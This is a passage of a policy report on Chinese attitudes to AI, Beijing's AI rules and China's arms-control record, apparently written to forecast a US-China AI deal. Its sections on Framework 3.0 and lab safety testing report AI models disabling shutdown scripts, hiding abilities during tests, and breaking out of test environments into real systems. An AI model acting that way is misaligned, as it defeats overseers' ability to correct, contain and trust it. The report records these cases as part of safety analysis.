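If rapid growth makes people optimistic about AI, they should be more optimistic in countries that have grown quickly since 2000 than in countries that have not. The table shows approximate inflation-adjusted growth in output per person alongside results from the two big surveys.

| Country | Output per person since 2000 | Say AI's benefits outweigh its risks (KPMG) | Trust their government to regulate AI (Ipsos) |
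|---|---|---|---|
| China | up nearly sixfold | 69% | no figure |
| India | roughly tripled | 55% | 65% |
| Indonesia | more than doubled | not surveyed | 76% |
| Poland | more than doubled | 42% | 61% |
| South Korea | roughly doubled | 49% | 46% |
| Thailand | nearly doubled | not surveyed | 70% |
| United States | up by more than a third | 35% | 31% |
| Japan | up by about a fifth | 41% | 32% |
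| United Arab Emirates | fell | 53% | not surveyed |

China and India fit the theory well, and the United States fits it fairly well. The other countries fit less well. Poland's economy has grown far faster than Japan's, yet Poles and Japanese are almost equally optimistic. South Koreans saw faster growth than Thais, but Ipsos found that Thais were among the most hopeful about AI's effect on jobs, along with people in China, Indonesia and Singapore. Output per person in the Emirates is lower than in 2000, partly because immigration has more than tripled the population, but a majority there is optimistic.

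Changes in attitudes over time don't closely follow economic growth either. Between 2022 and 2025, agreement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, where the economy was stagnant, and by nine in China.

A country's income level may matter as well as its growth. In the Melbourne survey, half of respondents in emerging economies thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 38 percent in advanced ones, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for age and education. They suggest that AI offers more where other services are scarce. A medical chatbot, for example, is more useful to someone who lives far from a good hospital. But China, which the study counts as an emerging economy, is 19 percentage points above the average for that group, so income can explain only part of its optimism.

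Comparing generations within China supports the theory better. Shan and Chua find that older people, who lived through more of the boom as adults, are more likely than younger people to see science and technology as a source of personal improvement and opportunity. Young people in mainland China are more positive than young people in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States, all of which became rich earlier.

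Shan and Chua explain the pattern with a theory about stages of development, in which poor societies welcome technology eagerly and richer ones pay more attention to its risks. If they are right, growth first raises enthusiasm and later reduces it. China's optimism would be partly temporary, and it could not support a forecast that Beijing will never restrain AI.

The generational evidence has its own weaknesses. Comparing age groups in this way can't show whether young people are cautious because of when they were born or because they are young, in which case they might become more positive as they age. The questions are also about science and technology in general rather than AI. Young people are the keenest users of AI, as Yang and Zhang found, although by 2023 they were also slightly more worried than older people about losing their jobs to it.

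### Products, trust and propaganda

The simplest alternative explanation is that people find AI products useful. A *New York Times* report from early 2026, reprinted in The Star as *Where are China's AI doomers?*, describes driverless taxis in more than a dozen Chinese cities, medical chatbots that save patients from queuing, and AI assistants in the map and shopping apps that people already use. Most leading Chinese models are free, and companies have given away money and luxury cars to attract users. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a Shanghai business school, told the newspaper that people like AI because it already helps them, while dangers such as unemployment still seem remote.

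Useful products help to explain the gap with America, but they don't explain why China stands out among emerging economies. In the Melbourne survey, 82 percent of people in China said they had experienced or seen benefits from AI, the same as the average for emerging economies, but people in China were much more likely to say that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Confidence in the rules is a more plausible explanation. In China, 69 percent of respondents thought existing safeguards were sufficient, compared with 55 percent across emerging economies and 37 percent in advanced ones. Across the whole survey, this belief was closely correlated with trust in AI (0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Some Chinese parents told the *New York Times* that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not allow anything harmful.

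Trust in government also predicts several countries' attitudes better than growth does. In Indonesia and Thailand, where people are hopeful about AI, at least 70 percent trust their government to regulate it. In Japan and the United States, where people are much less hopeful, fewer than a third do. Poland is again an exception, with high trust and low optimism. Stanford's chart has no figure for China. The relationship could also run the other way, since people who like AI may assume that somebody is overseeing it. Some people also give positive answers to every question, which could produce the same pattern.

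If Chinese people are optimistic about AI partly because they have confidence in how it is regulated, stricter rules could make AI more popular. Beijing would then have less reason to fear that the public would resent limits on a technology they like.

State media shape opinion by promoting AI and hiding some of its failures. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state outlets have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Wang adds that the authorities have censored articles about the risk of AI lowering the quality of creative work and about whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from foreign tools. Censorship can raise the optimism measured in surveys even when everyone answers honestly, because someone who never hears about a crash can sincerely tell a pollster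 that driverless cars are safe.

State media have also used the survey results. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), a short item that the state news agency published in September, focused on the 69 percent figure. It called the survey recent, although a survey with that result had closed 20 months earlier. It suggested that everyday benefits, stronger laws and a society used to rapid change could explain the optimism, and didn't mention censorship.

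National averages can't show how much each of these causes contributes. For instance, either recent growth or state media could explain the contrast between young people in mainland China and in Taiwan equally well. Growth probably helps explain why Chinese people expect change to be good for them, but it is unlikely to be the main reason China is so far ahead of other countries that also grew quickly.

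### Whether public opinion binds the leadership

Even firm public opposition to limits on AI would matter to a forecast only if China's leaders had to take notice of it, and Wang's account of Chinese policymaking suggests that they don't. In the United States, by contrast, courts, companies, unions, journalists and campaign groups all push AI policy in different directions. Parents have sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides, and environmental groups fight new data centres. Each of these bodies can turn private worry into pressure on politicians or companies without the government's permission.

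China has almost no equivalents. Since 2012 the government has closed down independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists, leaving people few ways to act together. In 2023 onlookers saw police questioning a man dressed as a surveillance camera at a Halloween parade in Shanghai. The next year the city confined the festivities to approved venues. Wang concludes that Beijing will come to any negotiation with a more unified position than Washington.

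The same freedom would help the leadership if it decided that a ceiling was in China's interest. It could use state newspapers and censors to present the agreement as a success.

Wang accepts that the authorities respond to some complaints. The state chose which worries to act on when it restricted chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent, and when a Chinese court ruled it illegal for a company to dismiss an employee because AI had taken over the job.

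Food delivery offers a clearer case of public anger changing technology policy. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into how delivery companies' algorithms kept cutting the time allowed for each order, leading couriers to run red lights to avoid penalties. The article spread across social media and caused an outcry. In July 2021 seven government bodies told the companies to stop judging couriers by the strictest times an algorithm could set. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, then required companies that manage workers by algorithm to protect those workers' rights.

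Public anger was probably not the only cause, because the leadership was already tightening its control over internet companies. But the anger seems to have drawn officials' attention to the couriers and shaped what officials did for them. It was aimed at private companies, whereas Lao Dongyan, the censored law professor, had criticised the state's own technology, starting with facial recognition on the Beijing subway in 2019.

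Chinese people therefore have the most influence over harms that they can see and that officials can blame on someone else. Job losses would be one such harm, and could push Beijing to limit how companies use AI. The leadership has much more freedom over limits on AI development, which people would notice less.

The leadership still watches public opinion. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences runs its surveys partly for that purpose, and Yang and Zhang urge the state to pay attention to how public feeling affects the spread of AI. Shan and Chua describe young people's optimism as an asset that reduces resistance to state plans. A government that thinks this way would want to know in advance how the Chinese public would see an agreement with Washington. It would worry most about appearing to give in to the Americans, and it could reduce that risk through the terms it negotiated and how it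 presented them.

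## How Beijing ranks development and security, and the limits it sets at home

The public, the courts and companies can rarely force the Chinese leadership to change course, so the limits it has already placed on technology are a good guide to its priorities. Officials justify those limits with the formula "development and security", which means that China must pursue economic development and state security together.

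### What the two words cover

Development covers jobs, living standards, and scientific and industrial strength. Security is a broader term in Chinese than in English, because the Chinese word, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security". Officials can use it for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or for a plot against the government. China's National Security Law of 2015 defines security by listing the state's power to govern first, ahead of sovereignty and the people's welfare. Officials call this political security, and in practice it means the Communist Party's hold on power.

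The formula doesn't settle which goal should give way. Zou (2026), in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, argues that a government concerned only with development would leave deepfakes unchecked, while one concerned only with security would hold back useful office assistants. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from the national committee for cybersecurity standards, makes AI innovation the "first priority" and, in the same sentence, preventing AI's risks the starting point and the goal. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement", as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

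The leadership decides where a baseline lies, though the word suggests a limit nobody may cross. The formula can therefore justify almost any decision, so Beijing's decisions are better evidence of how it ranks development and security.

### How the balance has moved since 2017

The 2017 AI plan put development first and scheduled the rules for later, with some regulations due by 2020, the first AI laws by 2025 and a fuller system by 2030. Security became a higher priority in 2020, when the Party devoted a section of its guidance for the next five-year plan to pursuing development and security together. Regulators also began cracking down on internet companies that year.

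The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed Beijing toward lighter regulation. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for chatbots that required everything they produced to be true and accurate. Under the final version, published three months later, companies only had to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted models that companies did not offer to the public. The government put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plan the same year, then dropped it in 2025.

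Since then officials have pushed harder on both. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China needed systems to monitor AI, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. In August the government launched "AI Plus", a strategy for spreading AI through industry, science, public services and government. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026 Xi compared AI to a horse that should run both fast and steadily, and Xinhua said in a commentary that safety measures were not meant to shackle it. The following month Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, said China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

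### The crackdown on internet companies

Between 2020 and 2022 Beijing showed how much it would pay for security when the two goals conflicted.

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. His payments company, Ant Group, was days away from raising about $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned Ma, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale two days before trading was due to start. Regulators also had financial reasons to act, because Ant arranged a large volume of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books.

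In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for preventing merchants from selling on rival sites. That summer the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, and within days the Cyberspace Administration opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The government then banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry, and limited under-18s to about three hours of online games a week.

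Most estimates of the fall in Chinese technology companies' market value range from $1 trillion to $2 trillion, depending on the dates and companies included. Alibaba's shares fell by about 80 percent between October 2020 and October 2022. The crackdown caused only part of these losses. Covid lockdowns, rising interest rates and American threats to expel Chinese companies from New York's exchanges also contributed. But Beijing continued the crackdown for well over a year while the losses mounted.

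Beijing eased its campaign against internet companies when the economy weakened. In March 2022 Liu He, the vice-premier in charge of the economy, promised to support the markets and finish the campaign soon. By July urban youth unemployment was about 20%. In December the leadership called on internet companies to create jobs and compete abroad, and in February 2025 Xi invited Jack Ma to a televised meeting with entrepreneurs, which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, also attended.

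For about 18 months, Beijing put security before growth. This is strong evidence that it will not always protect a successful technology industry. It is weaker evidence about how Beijing would treat frontier AI, because the targets were companies offering shopping, taxi rides, lessons and games. The government kept investing in chips and AI throughout, and it ranks frontier AI much closer to those than to consumer services.

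### The rules on AI

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register it with regulators and pass a security assessment. The model has to uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, respect individual rights and be reasonably transparent and reliable, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A national standard issued in April 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk to test for.

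An earlier technical document from 2024 shows how such testing works. The company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a list of forbidden topics, but no more than 5 percent of those on a list of harmless ones. Without this last condition, a company could pass with a chatbot that refused to discuss anything sensitive.

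These are limits on use. A company can train a model of any size and run it in its own laboratory without registering it. The standard affects development somewhat, because companies must filter their training data, but it doesn't cap a model's capability or the computing power used to train it. Limits on use can still delay products. Chinese companies waited until the end of August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, to open their chatbots to everyone.

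The other main rules also deal mostly with use.

| Rule | In force since | Main requirement | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm rules | March 2022 | Platforms register influential algorithms and let users turn recommendations off | Use |
| Deepfake rules | January 2023 | Services label realistic fakes and tell users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice | Use |
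| Chatbot rules | August 2023 | Companies register and test models before public release | Use, with some influence on training data |
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | AI-generated content carries visible labels and hidden markers | Use |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | The state supports AI research and strengthens oversight | Neither directly |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Developers improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users keep the final decision | Mostly use, with some demands on design |
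| Supreme court opinion on AI disputes | September 2026 | Companies act on complaints about harmful output, and nobody publishes a person's digital likeness without consent | Use |

The amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for a company and 1 million for a responsible individual. That is little money for Alibaba, but losing permission to operate would cost it far more. The hidden markers help investigators trace a fake video to its source, but Zou acknowledges that the tools for removing them keep improving. Narrower rules include the ban on AI romantic partners for minors, covered in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety.

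Most of this system deals with political content, fraud and ordinary consumer harm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does little so far to prevent catastrophes, but that regulators could extend it. Officials already test chatbots for forbidden political statements. They could also test whether a model helps users make a pathogen and refuse to register any that does, though companies could still train such models.

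American critics of China's AI rules should compare them with America's. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, many Chinese experts think China already has a fairly complete system of AI governance, and ask why the United States, which lacks even a basic federal framework, should lead the discussion of AI safety. They have a point about ordinary products, but California has gone further than China on catastrophic risks. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing those risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent danger to life.

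### Framework 3.0 and loss of control

China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 writes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, is the fullest official account of what could go wrong with AI. Its third version came out on 14 September 2026.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the first two versions treated loss of control. The 2024 version included a warning that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In 2025 the committee added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About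 Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the committee also paid more attention in that version to the abuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

According to version 3.0, some of the warning signs have already appeared. TC260 cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task and others that hid their abilities when they detected a test. It also describes models that broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last case closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

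The framework's preface goes further, warning that AI is showing signs of improving itself and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human foresight and control. American advocates of a slowdown say much the same. The framework appeared on the day that the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun dismissed the American warnings as fear-mongering. The next day, Guo cited the framework as part of China's efforts to keep AI safe, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

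The new version also treats the risks of AI agents and robots separately. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television report, explains that what an agent does online can now cause harm in the physical world. TC260 also wants work on shared international guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. It counts export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. Chinese negotiators could therefore present easing American controls as a safety measure, which Washington would be unlikely to accept.

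The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Wen calls it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to, which gives companies some reason to follow it. But the means of checking whether they do are incomplete. Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre says in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks regular specialist testing of models' safeguards and of contaminated training data.

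In July 2026 Xi himself called for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI, in the translation in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, favours a halt to frontier AI and collected such statements to show that China might cooperate. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that AI able to improve itself could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. A specialist interviewed for ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the subject had risen much higher on the leadership's agenda by early 2026, but that China's leaders had not made up their minds about it.

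### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin's list of AI's dangers is rather different. The Cyberspace Administration's magazine published the minister's essay on 13 September, the day before Framework 3.0 came out. Chen names six risks:

1. Hostile forces can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, threatening political security.
2. AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier. Chen singles out two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
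3. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect secrets, while Chinese users leak data by putting it into foreign AI products.
4. Some countries use technology controls and closed models to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms and unclear responsibility for automated decisions strain the systems that govern society.
6. AI is changing warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

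The listed risks do not include loss of control. Only the fifth is mainly about the technology itself, and the others are largely about what opponents might do with it or deny to China.

In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen calls for tighter security reviews, a platform for monitoring AI risks and faster work on laws covering AI research as well as its use. But Chen also wants more research into chips, software and the basic principles of AI. Fear of American hacking tools gives Chen good reason to want better Chinese models to defend against them, and little reason to want Chinese development to slow down.

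Chen heads an intelligence service, so he would naturally emphasise spies and subversion, and his essay doesn't prove that the leadership ignores the risk of losing control of AI. But he would probably have a say on inspections, and an agreement presented only as protection against that risk would not address most of what worries him. A mutual promise not to use AI agents against power grids might interest him more.

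### Keeping the strongest models at home

In mid-2026 the Ministry of Commerce met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss whether to limit foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Quartz. The models discussed included open-weight models and some that companies had not yet released. Reuters cited three people with knowledge of the talks. The talks had no timetable, and Reuters stressed that they might lead to nothing.

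Legal scholars had already proposed a three-level scheme, which a journal of the Supreme People's Court published after a meeting in May. Ordinary open-source software would need only registration. More sensitive systems would have to pass a security review, and companies would have to keep the most powerful ones inside China or not release them at all.

Three motives are mixed here, and they have different implications for an agreement with Washington. Secrecy seems to have been the strongest. The ministry that convened the meetings runs China's export controls, and it also discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could invest in AI companies. Beijing had recently blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. A government motivated by secrecy would keep building powerful models but share fewer of them.

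The second motive was cyber defence. Officials feared that someone could use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese systems, and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called for China to build an equivalent. Cyber defence is therefore a reason to develop AI faster while restricting who gets the results.

The reporting gives less support for safety in the stricter sense as a motive, though the scholars' scheme would serve it. A company can correct a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, not releasing it would protect both Chinese people and Americans. This motive could lead to a shared rule on release, and perhaps to a ceiling if officials decided that even an unreleased model was too dangerous.

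By late October Beijing had introduced new export controls on AI. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* concluded that these would not end open-weight releases. However strict they become, export controls leave companies free to build AI.

### Safety work in laboratories and companies

Some Chinese researchers have proposed going further than the government. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the worst risks of frontier AI. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable danger. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight. If a model crosses a red line, its developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it.

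One red line, for example, is a model that makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain or spread. The framework recommends measuring this with standard tests of dangerous biological knowledge and laboratory skills. It also recommends that developers predict a new model's abilities from the performance of smaller models before training starts. If applied strictly, this would limit development by requiring developers to stop at a measured level of danger rather than on a set date.

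The laboratory then used the approach to test leading Chinese and foreign models. In a report published the same month, it found that none had crossed a red line. None had reached the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research either, but some models trained to reason at length had reached it for copying themselves or for deception. Most models had reached it for persuading and manipulating people, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also reached it for biological and chemical risks.

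Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's results were similar to Anthropic's. Two rivals would find it easier to agree on a threshold if they measured the same dangers in similar ways.

The 2025 results are already out of date. Concordia AI, which tracks the risks of frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stalled. By August, its risk scores had risen severalfold and a number of models had crossed a key threshold. That month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a British government test environment, so Chinese models have begun to show the behaviour that Framework 3.0 warns about.

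Chinese companies have promised less than the Shanghai framework recommends. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test models before release and throughout their use, to have people attack the models to find weaknesses, and to fix what they found. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version that added the risk of abuse in "frontier fields".

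The commitments don't specify a level of danger at which a company would have to stop. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a company states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what results will count as too dangerous, and what it will do if a model produces such results. Most leading American companies have published such policies. They set their own thresholds and can change them, which weakens the promise, but outsiders can at least see when the thresholds change.

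Chinese companies also publish less about their results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves, but hasn't disclosed what it found. In November 2025, however, a government research institute reported on 15 code-writing models from Chinese developers and rated two of them high-risk.

Practice has changed somewhat since then. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance had set up a new safety department and Moonshot had made Kimi less useful for cyberattacks. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, notes that Liang and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie now speak publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment. These steps are voluntary, and the companies still intend to build more capable models.

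### Restraint at home and limits agreed with a rival

Beijing can restrain powerful companies within days and will accept large losses to do it, so general enthusiasm for technology alone wouldn't make it refuse limits. It also has much of what it would need to enforce a limit on AI in China, including a register of public models and officials with experience testing them.

But Beijing wrote its domestic rules for its own purposes, above all political control, and can relax them without asking anyone, as it did for the internet companies when growth faltered. If it agreed a ceiling on AI with Washington, it could relax that ceiling only with American consent or by breaking its word. It would probably also have to let outsiders learn something about its data centres and unreleased models, at a time when its officials are looking for ways to keep more of that information secret.

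A shared limit would restrain the American models that Chen fears, which China's domestic rules can't do. China's record at home can't show whether its leaders would give up some of their own freedom in return for American restraint, because its chatbot rules never required anything of the Americans.

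## Limits China has accepted on other technologies, and whether it kept them

China's leaders have sometimes accepted limits in return for restraint by other countries, most clearly on nuclear and chemical weapons, and more slowly on carbon emissions. They have also refused limits that would have fixed China in a weaker position, and have broken or outgrown some promises to Washington.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

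The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon by then keep their weapons for the time being, while all other members promise never to acquire any. China is one of the five, but it stayed out for 24 years and condemned the treaty as an American and Soviet monopoly (Zhan, *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, 2022).

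When China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, it gave up the right to help other countries build nuclear weapons but kept its own. Joining gave it respectability it badly needed, because Western governments had shunned Beijing since the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* reported the decision in August 1991, during the visit by Japan's prime minister that restored normal relations between the two countries. Sha Zukang, later China's chief negotiator on the nuclear test ban, gives another reason in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016). He says the Americans and Soviets were signing one arms agreement after another, and a big country like China had to show it was willing to cooperate.

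Sha also says that Beijing nearly changed its position in 1995, when the treaty's members had to decide whether to extend it for 25 years or permanently. He had spent almost three years working with American diplomats for a permanent extension, but when he arrived in New York he learned that supporters of the 25-year term had won the argument in Beijing. He told colleagues that most of China's friends in the developing world already backed a permanent extension, and that a 25-year term would encourage countries to start preparing their own weapons. Beijing then returned to its earlier position. Sha has an obvious interest in this version, but if it is roughly right, China's position on a major treaty was still open after its delegation had arrived.

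China's early compliance was poor. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets for machines that enrich uranium. After American protests, Beijing promised in May 1996 not to help nuclear plants that were closed to international inspectors. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) reports that China gradually tightened its export rules over the decade. The U.S. State Department's annual report on whether other countries keep their arms control agreements (2025) no longer lists China among its cases under this treaty.

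### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 required more of China because it limits development. A country that can't test its warheads will struggle to design new ones, so the treaty works much like a freeze. It also preserved the lead of the United States, which had carried out more than 1,000 tests, while China stopped at 45.

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report published by Stanford University, explains that Beijing put economic development first, wanted a peaceful world in which to pursue it, and already had a nuclear force it considered effective. China had kept testing to make sure of that force. It tested a weapon on 5 October 1993, the same day it promised to help finish the treaty by 1996, and carried out six more tests before it stopped. In the talks it fought hardest over inspections,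 which it feared other countries would abuse, and over a rule that every country able to test must join before the treaty takes full legal effect.

That rule has kept the treaty out of force for 30 years. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, though both say they observe it.

In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time Washington had directly accused Beijing of breaking the ban on nuclear tests. DiNanno said the Chinese had hidden the test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. In hard rock like that at China's test site, a cavity can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton explosion could register as one of 10 to 20 tons.

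The treaty organisation's sensors picked up two tiny tremors that day, 12 seconds apart. But the network is built to detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and the organisation's head said the data could not establish the cause. Norwegian seismologists found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake. China called the charge a pretext for new American tests, which Trump had announced three months earlier. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* pointed out that the State Department's 2025 compliance report had not mentioned the alleged test. But PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the United States complained in 2020 that China had blocked the organisation's access to data from its sensors. The accusation remains unproven. Inspectors could visit the site only if the treaty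 were in force, and both governments share the blame for the fact that it isn't.

### The size of the arsenal

No agreement limits how many warheads China may have, and the number has grown from about 290 in 2019 to about 620. *China’s Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) finds that the new weapons use designs China completed before it stopped testing. The test ban therefore did little to limit the buildup.

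In Zhang's account, the size of China's nuclear arsenal has always depended on which country its leaders feared most. During the 1980s they decided it was large enough to strike back at Soviet cities, and stopped building. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main adversary, and worried that American missile defences and precision weapons could leave China unable to retaliate. Beijing still says it keeps its forces at the "minimum level required for national security", but the leadership decides what that level is, so the arsenal can double in seven years without any change of policy.

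China refuses to negotiate a cap on its nuclear arsenal. Its ambassador told a disarmament conference that three-way talks with Washington and Moscow would be "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible", WTOP reported. The government's position is that the countries with the largest arsenals must make deep cuts first (State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, 2025). When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed only to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, 2026). An analyst quoted in Cole's *Winners and Losers from Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026) counted that as a Chinese success.

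The argument about fairness is self-serving, but the relative sizes of the stockpiles support it. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the American or the Russian stockpile. A common ceiling of 1,000 would be a different offer, because it would let China keep building while the other two dismantled most of their warheads. Neither has proposed one, so nobody knows whether Beijing would accept it.

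China has more readily agreed to notify other countries of missile launches. It has an agreement with Russia to do so, and it told several countries before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China signed in 1993 and ratified in 1997, bans making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Because many ordinary industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons, members must declare certain civilian factories and open them to foreign inspectors. China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other country by its own government's count, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites.

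China gave up little by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country with nuclear weapons has little need of nerve gas, and staying out would have hurt China's growing chemical industry, because the convention restricts trade with non-members. China also stood to benefit, because the convention obliges Japan to remove the chemical weapons its army left in China in 1945, which Beijing says have since injured or killed more than 2,000 people.

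American officials have doubted China's compliance. According to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*, the State Department said in 2001 that China had an active programme and possibly a secret stockpile, but in 2005 claimed only that China kept the capacity to start production. Routine inspections can't settle such a dispute, because inspectors go to the sites a country has declared. Any member of the convention can also demand a search of a suspicious site elsewhere, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

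The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. China joined in 1984, and the US State Department believes China had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s. The department's 2025 report also raises concerns about research on toxins at Chinese military medical institutes. It finds Russia and North Korea in violation of the convention, but not China. Beijing has never admitted to an offensive programme, denies having broken the convention and calls for binding verification. The United States rejected a draft verification system in 2001, arguing that it would expose American companies' secrets without catching violators.

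### Reactors, embryos and CFCs

Five days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the Chinese government stopped approving new nuclear power stations. It began approving coastal ones again in late 2012 but kept the halt on inland sites, where an accident could contaminate rivers that supply millions of people. Developers had already spent heavily on three inland projects. A county government across the Yangtze from one of them had publicly objected, which is rare. The inland halt was still in place in 2025. By then China had more than 55 reactors, up from 13 at the time of the accident, so the government had restricted where companies could build without giving up nuclear power.

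China's law on gene-edited babies also followed a shock. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered as embryos. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried no criminal penalty, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and jailed him for three years. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited or cloned embryo has been a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The law limits how the technology is used, and scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory. No later case of gene-edited babies has come to light in China.

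China made both decisions on its own, without requiring rivals to do anything in return. The decisions show that officials can act quickly after an accident or a scandal, and that the resulting rule can be narrow.

China joined the ozone treaty in 1991, which required its factories to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Richer countries helped pay for the change. In 2018 foreign scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising. The following year they traced much of the increase to two provinces in eastern China without entering the country, using air samples from South Korea and Japan. Private companies that made insulating foam had been using the gas illegally. Officials in Beijing at first questioned the scale of the problem, then raided factories, and by 2019 the emissions had fallen sharply.

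### Climate

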